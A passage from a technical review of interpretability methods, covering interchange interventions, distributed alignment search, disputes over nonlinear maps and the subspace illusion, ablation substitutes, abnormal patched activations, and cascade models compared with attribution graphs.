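| [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| [1, 3, 5] with the intermediate sum from [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The researcher then picks the activation that might hold the intermediate sum and copies it from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5]. This patch is called an interchange intervention. An output of 14 is evidence that the activation serves as the intermediate sum. Copying the entire hidden state would give 15.

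If the network instead added the last two numbers first, its intermediate sum would be 8 on the first input and 11 on the second, and replacing 8 with 11 would give 1 + 11 = 12. The two algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary sums, so only the intervention can distinguish them.

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the exchange on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A network can answer every unpatched input correctly and still have a low IIA. For example, a network that adds all three numbers in a single step may have no separate intermediate sum to exchange.

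### Learning which directions to exchange

Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method for finding the right directions is called distributed alignment search (DAS). It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates to exchange.
2. Run the clean and counterfactual inputs and record both activation vectors.
3. Rotate both vectors, copy the chosen coordinates from the counterfactual vector into the clean one, and rotate the result back.
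4. Let the network finish its computation from the patched vector.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the answer predicted by the algorithm becomes more likely, and repeat with new pairs. The network's own weights stay frozen.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a compact formula for the patch:

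patched h = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h(clean) + D R h(counterfactual)]

R is the rotation, D keeps only the chosen coordinates, and I − D keeps the rest. The training objective is

loss = − average of log p(algorithm's answer | patched h)

When R is a rotation, this is the same kind of patch that Xu and colleagues used to restore a concept subspace, with their P equal to R⁻¹DR. DAS, however, chooses the subspace by how the patch affects the answer.

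Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The proposed algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. DAS found a subspace for each comparison and reached 100% IIA. It also reached 100% IIA on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In that test, the variable was whether the first word implies the second.

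The two perfect scores mean different things. In the language model, the subspace for the relation contained separate representations of the two words. Exchanging both words also exchanges the relation between them, so the model need not have worked out the relation by that layer. In the small network, the subspaces did not split into representations of the objects. A perfect IIA therefore shows that later layers get the information from that subspace, but the model may not have computed the variable yet. To check, a researcher can look for the variable's inputs inside the subspace.

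### Checking a price against two limits

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt contained a price and an instruction to say "yes" only if the price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Ordinary DAS needs a separate search for each possible number of coordinates, so Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation.

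They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Proposed algorithm | Variable exchanged | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then the rest | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Check each limit separately | The result of each check | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
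| Treat the limits as a single range | The range | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The algorithms that check limits fit much better. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy of 0.85 because a patch sometimes corrects a mistake.

Wu and colleagues tested every fifth layer and could exchange the results of the checks in two places: around layer 10 at the position just after the price, and in later layers at the final token. Scores dropped at the tokens in between. They infer from these scores that the model finishes the checks near layer 10, then copies the results to the final token to produce the answer.

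Changing the answer words supports this separation. Subspaces learned with "yes" and "no" still worked with "True" and "False", reaching an IIA of 0.83 at best, but they transferred poorly in the top layers at the final token. The model therefore seems to select the answer word only near the end of its computation.

The subspaces also transferred in other ways. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored an IIA of 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 when Wu and colleagues changed them to 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions lowered the highest IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. IIA reached 0.71 even on prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, so the model may carry out similar steps when it fails.

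The evidence is weaker on where the model compares the price with the lower limit. A subspace that stored the two values together, for later layers to compare, would pass the same exchange tests, as the pair of words did in the sentence task. Layer 10 is therefore a good candidate for where later layers get the information, but the comparison could finish in a later layer.

### Keeping track of what a character believes

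Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a longer sequence of steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in her container, and the correct answer is coffee.

"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" proposes that the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. The model uses these labels to identify the relevant drink, and only then retrieves the drink's name. The paper calls each retrieval a lookback. In a lookback, the model keeps one copy of a label beside the information and another at a later token, and attention matches the two copies to fetch the information.

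To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. If the activation held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only "the first drink", the model should retrieve that drink from the original story and output "beer", the wrong answer to both prompts. The output was "beer" for patches in layers 34–52 and "tea" for patches after layer 56.

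| Layers | Where the patch works | What the activation appears to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Whether each is first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The labels of the matching character and object, and the drink's own label |
| 34–52 | Final token | The label of the required drink |
| From 56 | Final token | The name of the drink |

The test for the earliest labels holds some activations fixed, as do the runs that distinguish a chain from other mechanisms. Patching the character and object tokens alone should not change the answer, because both copies of each label change together and still match. Prakash and colleagues therefore held the drink tokens at their clean activations so that only one copy changed. The model retrieved the other drink only when they held those tokens, so patching one place at a time would have missed this step.

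Prakash and colleagues found a similar gap when the story included a sentence saying that one character could see the other. Patching that sentence at layers 10–23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both sets of tokens together changed the answer. They interpret this as another lookback, in which the two copies must match. This part of their account is less secure, because a gradual transfer of information between the tokens could also explain the gap.

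Each experiment used 80 stories that the model answered correctly. Subspaces were found by learning which of a set of directions derived from the model's activations to exchange, rather than by learning a rotation. Patching the whole residual stream gave the same pattern for the two steps at the final token. The evidence for these two steps is unusually convincing because the pair of stories was chosen to separate the label from the drink without a learned map.

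### An algorithm for every network

*What's in a Name?* (2026) uses DAS to learn one direction per layer in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that controls whether the model guesses what a drug does from part of its name or responds that no such drug exists. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual interpretation of a high IIA, that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm.

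Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, challenge that interpretation. A rotation is only one way to convert activations into variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated nonlinear maps, provided that they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, with no further limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

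1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them one by one, as with finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The conditions are mild. Ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

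The addition example gives an intuition for why the result holds. Suppose a network adds [1, 3, 5] in a single step and never computes 1 + 3. By the second condition, its activation still identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the intermediate sum, 4, from that activation. When the researcher replaces 4 with 9, the output should become 9 + 5 = 14. By the third condition, some activation makes the network output 14, and the reverse map can return it. The intervention then succeeds as if the network had computed the intermediate sum, although the map did the addition.

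The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, the learned map gave over 80% IIA in a small network with random weights. They then applied the method to Pythia models on the indirect-object task, with the order of the names as the proposed variable.

The nonlinear map reached nearly perfect IIA in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although neither had learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network can do the task.

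The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In the trained network for pairs of objects, the nonlinear map gave close to perfect IIA in all three layers, but rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. Rotations alone would have suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer available in the third layer. Anyone who uses IIA to locate a stage boundary therefore needs to report which maps the search allowed.

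### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which are much less able to carry out the algorithm themselves. In Pythia 410M, the IIA of linear maps rose with the model's accuracy during training and approached 100% only in the finished model. However, this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. If they don't, a linear search will miss real variables, while an unrestricted search finds variables everywhere. Sutter and colleagues' title refers to this dilemma.

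Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that some small recurrent networks store information nonlinearly. For a repeated sequence, such a network encodes the symbol in a vector's direction and the position in the vector's size. But they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had been shown to need a nonlinear map.

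They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. But they argue that most of these alignments explain very little, because a good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child uses the proposed algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this.

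Testing on new inputs exposes some false alignments. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences of the same kind, but IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. Wu and colleagues had earlier applied Boundless DAS to an untrained version of Alpaca's underlying model. It reached up to 69% IIA, close to the 66% that comes from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in all the transfer tests. Testing on new names, limits or answer words is therefore a stronger check than testing on held-out examples from the same template.

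Another option is to prefer the simplest map that works. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned the indirect-object algorithm with Pythia 410M at every point in training, but maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. The complexity needed to reach a given IIA may therefore be more informative about the network than the IIA alone. Geiger and colleagues add that networks that generalise well often learn compact solutions, which is a reason to favour simple algorithms too. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and researchers who train probes never settled the same question.

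### Linear maps can mislead too

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS, which learns a rotation, to search for the carried digit in four-digit addition. On held-out problems, exchanging the candidate variable produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The models may still have such a variable, since the search can fail or the variable may be nonlinear. A failure like this makes it tempting to try a more flexible map than a rotation.

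In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a representation of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which is over 99% accurate on two-digit addition. Replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotated the representation did not produce this change consistently. The exchange worked much better when the map could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. But the researchers argue that this map joined a direction that differs between problems with and without a carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer when patched.

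DAS can also find a variable that no English speaker would expect. In a search of Pythia 1B for a feature that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", it found one that strongly influenced the verb.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, d, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". The second, s, is 1 for both, and the network says "is" when s is positive and "are" when it is negative. The network never uses d to choose the verb. Now define two new coordinates:

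z₁ = d

z₂ = s + 1.5d

Reversing this map gives s = z₂ − 1.5z₁. For "the man", z₁ is −1 and z₂ is −0.5. Replacing z₁ with its value for "the woman", +1, gives s = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, so the network outputs "are". The exchange has the predicted effect only because the map links gender to the verb.

A rotation can produce the same error, but it cannot stretch the difference between the two sentences. In this example, the best rotation lowers s from 1 to 0, so s never becomes negative. If d were −3 and +3, a rotation could lower s to −2. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create a false feature of this kind if one direction separates the two groups clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The direction that controls the output need not be dormant, since the network may use it normally on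 other inputs.

A map of the patched outputs helps distinguish false features from real ones. Sutter and colleagues moved activations across the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For subject-verb number agreement, the original activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. For the gender and carry features, both groups of original activations lay where the intervention had no effect, and the direction separating the groups was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

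Sutter and colleagues also tested whether Llama needs the supposed carry feature. Removing its two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. Llama therefore adds almost as well without a feature that appears to control the carry. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, so they treat the small drop as strong evidence that the feature is false, but not as proof.

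## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

When Sutter and colleagues patched the false carry feature in Llama, the model's answers changed, although the model adds almost as well without the feature. Interventions can mislead in this way if they put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. The later layers still compute an output from that state, but the output shows how the network normally works only if the state resembles ones it normally enters. Even a simple ablation raises this problem, because there is no neutral value to replace a component's output with.

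### What each substitute leaves in place

| Substitute | What it leaves in place | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even output that is the same for every input | Zero may be far from the component's usual values |
| Mean over a set of inputs | Whatever is constant across the set | No single input may produce the average |
| Value from a random input in the set | Whatever is constant across the set | It carries specific information about the wrong input |
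| Value from a matched counterfactual | Everything the two inputs share | Shared information may still help with the task |
| Optimised constant | Nothing that varies with the input | The constant may be one that no input produces |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a case where two substitutes for a connection's signal lead to different circuits and neither is wrong. A tiny transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, so the connection seems essential. It seems unnecessary when its signal is instead replaced with the signal from another input, because the two signals are identical. Whether working out the positions counts as part of the task therefore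 depends on the choice of substitute.

The same choice affects the indirect-object circuit, which reached 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they used values from individual counterfactual sentences instead. When they ablated connections rather than whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They recommend using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and averages if the researcher takes that expectation as given.

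*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a substitute value can harm a network's performance. The first is deletion, which removes information about the input, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. The second is spoofing, which inserts false information and can make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

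For example, suppose a component outputs 10 on half of the inputs and 12 on the other half, and a later step passes the number on unchanged. Replacing the component's output with zero gives an average squared error of 122. Replacing it with its value on a random input gives 2, and replacing it with its mean, 11, gives 1. All three replacements delete the same information, so any error above 1 comes from spoofing.

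Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average, which researchers find by gradient descent. No substitute chosen independently of the input can do better, because its average damage is an average over constants and can't be lower than that of the best constant. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the value with zero, 17.7% as much as using the value from a random input, and 33.0% as much as using the mean.

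The change of method altered two conclusions:

- With the other substitutes they compared, Li and Janson found circuits for the indirect-object task that were smaller than the published one and had 84–85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less, so the published circuit looks much closer to the best possible.
- In factual recall, they replaced the subject with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token of GPT-2 XL then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. The average for layers around 15–23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%, which makes the location much sharper.

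However, optimal ablation minimises error rather than distance from normal activations. When researchers fit constants for hundreds of omitted connections together with the circuit, the constants might also perform part of the circuit's function, such as raising the scores of all names.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zeros, means and resampled values as replacements for a model's components. The choice changed the results by at most seven percentage points when a set of components was removed, but it mattered more when only that set was kept and all the others were replaced. In that second test, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros score highest partly because they also delete the components that oppose the answer.

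*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares replacing activations with zeros and with means for small sets of units in seven models. In five models whose mean activations are close to zero, the drops in accuracy from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988–0.999). In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on grade-school maths by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. The choice between zeros and means may therefore matter less for small ablations in some newer models, but many of the best-known circuits were found in GPT-2.

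### Mixing two normal activations

A patch can create an abnormal state even when every number in it comes from a normal run. Grant and colleagues prove this with a disc of radius r, which represents all the activations that a network produces for one class of inputs. Measured from the centre, one activation is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

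√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 41% beyond the edge. In general, a patch that combines a first coordinate u₁ with a second coordinate v₂ leaves the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

Patching can produce a point outside a disc of radius r because the coordinates constrain each other. The first can equal r only when the second is 0. Among convex shapes, patching is always safe only in a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. Rotating the coordinates first, as DAS does, doesn't help, because a disc keeps its shape when rotated. The proof shows that some pairs of activations produce an abnormal mixture, but many other pairs do not.

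Researchers can't simply avoid all such mixtures, because the test that distinguishes a chain from the alternatives combines a disturbed A with a clean B.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models:

- A mean-difference patch adds the difference between two groups' average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes an activation using a few learned features, replaces the activation with its own reconstruction.
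- Boundless DAS exchanges a learned subspace, as in the experiments on Alpaca's price comparisons.

They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because some changes have no effect on later layers.

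### Harmless and harmful divergence

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If a later layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result the same, since W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless for claims about the layer's output. It could still matter for a claim about individual weights, because the products of individual weights and inputs do change.

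A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it produces the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs never use. Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activations should change their class to A.

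| Activation | h | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce class A, but the first does so only through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. The second also creates an activation that the network never produces, but it produces class A through u₁, as natural class A activations do.

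The hidden pathway can also affect behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which the network outputs when a separate context signal is strong enough. With their weights, the signal normally has to exceed 1.25, but after the first patch it only has to exceed 0.75. The patch therefore appears to work perfectly when the signal is 0.5, but when it is 1 the patched network outputs C, although it would output A for a natural class A input. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

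### A penalty for abnormal activations

To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the map for DAS:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × penalty

penalty = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

Here ĥ is the patched activation, and t is the average of natural activations that have the values the patch should produce. The first term penalises distance from t, the second rewards pointing in the same direction, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. On Alpaca's price task, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

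They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces of the proposed variables, using artificial activations with two known features. Training with this penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes.

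The penalty treats harmful and harmless divergence alike, and a small remaining divergence may still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the price dataset that Grant and colleagues had to generate them. The proposed algorithm determines which examples to average, so the penalty can't show that the algorithm is wrong.

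### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search for a subspace can find one that controls the output but plays no part in the normal computation. Their toy network copies a number x into two of its three hidden units, then computes the output from all three:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows the result of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

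| What the patch exchanges | Patched h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch takes the difference between the two runs along the mixed direction, 4/√2, and adds it to the clean activation as the vector (2, 2, 0). That difference comes entirely from h₁, but the patch writes half of it into h₂, where it affects the output. The result is the same as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally carries the signal.

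Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. They then removed the ineffective part of the direction and patched again. For comparison, they did the same with a direction in the residual stream, where they treated whatever the name movers' attention does not use as ineffective.

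| Patch | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that has no effect by itself was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both tests. DAS could find a direction with a stronger effect even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so it can succeed without a learned function in that layer.

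They also offer an explanation for why engineers can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, the usual weight edits are nearly equivalent to changing one such mixed direction. The edit can therefore create a new route to the answer instead of changing an existing one.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the mixed directions as discoveries about distributed representations.

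The first argument is that even h₃, the direction that carries x, fails the test of removing the ineffective part. The vector (0, 0, 1) splits into an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch keeps only 20% of its original effect.

That figure assumes the remainder is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patches with vectors of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full output of 5. But the mixed direction then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the toy network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's broader point. A real MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions instead of one, so the test can be more informative there.

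The second argument concerns what the network computes. Its output can also be written as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this reading, the network copies x in two ways and cancels one of them. The patch changes the first term to 5 and leaves the others alone, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible but consider it unlikely in real models, because every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights, would then probably contain such a cancelling pair.

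Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that halving a tiny logit difference hardly matters, since it might only move a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall reduces the odds from 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may do no more than produce the other prompt's answer.

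Both groups locate the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8 and find little sign of it in the MLP. They disagree about whether a mixed direction is part of the network's mechanism. The answer depends on whether components such as MLPs are natural units of explanation or only one way to divide up the computation. For someone looking for processing stages, the random-weight result matters more, because it means that a successful subspace patch in an MLP is not enough to show that the layer performs a stage.

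### Checks and their costs

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches use the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by adding pathways to four language models. Without intervention, the pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so if switching them off reversed an intervention's result, that intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

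The most obvious check, measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, worked badly. Liu and Chen scored each check by how often it ranked a success through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a gendered-pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

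Automatic thresholds can also flag normal activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is above 2. This distance adjusts for the normal spread in each direction. A typical activation with d dimensions lies about √d from the mean, or about 28 for a 768-dimensional stream, so the library would flag almost everything unless it rescales the distance. It also labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if patching it has a large effect, but a patch that works by the right mechanism can have a large effect too.

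A better check is to rerun each successful patch while forcing every later MLP neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs with the same answer. When Liu and Chen did this, answers that depended on unusual activity weakened. The check scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but 0.59–0.70 in the two Pythia models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. No version they tried was reliable for such pathways in every model.

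| Check | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the ablation with another substitute | Whether the conclusion depends on the substitute | One more set of runs, or gradient descent for optimised constants |
| Patch the whole component, then the subspace without its ineffective part | A mixed direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues found | Two more patches per pair of inputs; hard to define outside an MLP |
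| Repeat the search with random weights | Whether the method succeeds without a learned function | A complete new search |
| Add the abnormal part of the patched activation to other natural activations | Whether later layers ignore it | A sample of natural activations and a rerun for each one tested |
| Hold later neurons within their natural ranges | Dependence on unusual activity in single neurons | Natural runs for each answer, then one more run per patch |
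| Repeat the patch in varied contexts | Hidden changes in behaviour | One more run per context, with no guarantee of finding them all |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the first check, repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Liu and Chen applied the range check to unmodified models and found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5 7B, DAS still succeeded when they forced it to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal, and about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their natural ranges.

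## Processing that runs in parallel, repeats or spreads across tokens

Even an intervention that keeps a network in a normal state can mislead a researcher who assumes that each process finishes before the next one starts. Processes may overlap, run in parallel, repeat, or spread over many tokens. Psychologists dealt with overlapping processes long before researchers began patching transformers.

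### Processes that overlap

In 1979, James McClelland proposed the cascade model of mental processing, in which all processes run continuously and pass on partial results. In the reaction-time example, a person would begin preparing the key press while still identifying the digit. An experimental factor can change how quickly a process responds, how good its final output is, or both.

In a simple version, each process closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its output and its input in every millisecond, and the person responds when the last output reaches a threshold. If one process is clearly slower than the rest, the reaction time is approximately

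RT ≈ τ × [ln(A / (A − θ)) − Σ ln(1 − τᵢ / τ)]

Here τ is the time constant of the slowest process (a larger value means a slower process), the τᵢ are the time constants of the faster ones, θ is the threshold, and A is the level the last output would eventually reach. Each faster process has its own term in the sum, so the delays from slowing two of them add up. Suppose τ is 100 ms, two faster processes have time constants of 20 and 10 ms, and the threshold is 90% of A. The reaction time is 263 ms. Doubling the 20 ms constant adds 29 ms, doubling the 10 ms constant adds 12 ms, and doubling both adds 41 ms.

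McClelland found that processes that overlap the whole time can produce the same additive pattern as strict stages. Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, cite this result against treating additive effects as evidence for strict stages.

The cascade also violates the strict-stage prediction that factors affecting different stages have additive effects. Lowering A by 5% while the threshold stays the same delays the response by 64 ms when τ is 100 ms and by 96 ms when τ is 150 ms. A factor that worsens one process's output therefore interacts with a factor that slows a second process, if the second process is the slowest. Donders's subtraction method fails too, because an overlapping process has no separate duration to subtract.

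A transformer's layers run one after another, so processes in a single pass don't overlap in time as McClelland's do, but they can overlap in depth. Every layer receives the residual stream whether or not earlier layers have finished a particular computation, so two computations can spread over the same range of layers without either using the other's result.

### Tracing parallel paths

To find such paths without guessing them in advance, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which are maps of how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. The procedure has five steps:

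1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, give the substitute the original model's attention patterns, and add error terms for whatever it fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later one. With the attention patterns and error terms fixed, these effects are linear: a feature's activation times the weight of the connection.
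4. Drop the features and connections that hardly affect the output, and group features with related meanings.
5. Suppress or activate those groups in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same answer differently from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output for this check. Their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically and are not evidence that it is correct.

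One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. Together, these features promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features instead and hardly changed the Texas features. Sternberg called this selective pattern separate modifiability. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

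The model uses an intermediate fact, but it identifies the state and represents the request for a capital on separate branches, then combines them. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which work alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Ordinary prompts may never produce such values, so the interventions carry some of the risks of abnormal states.

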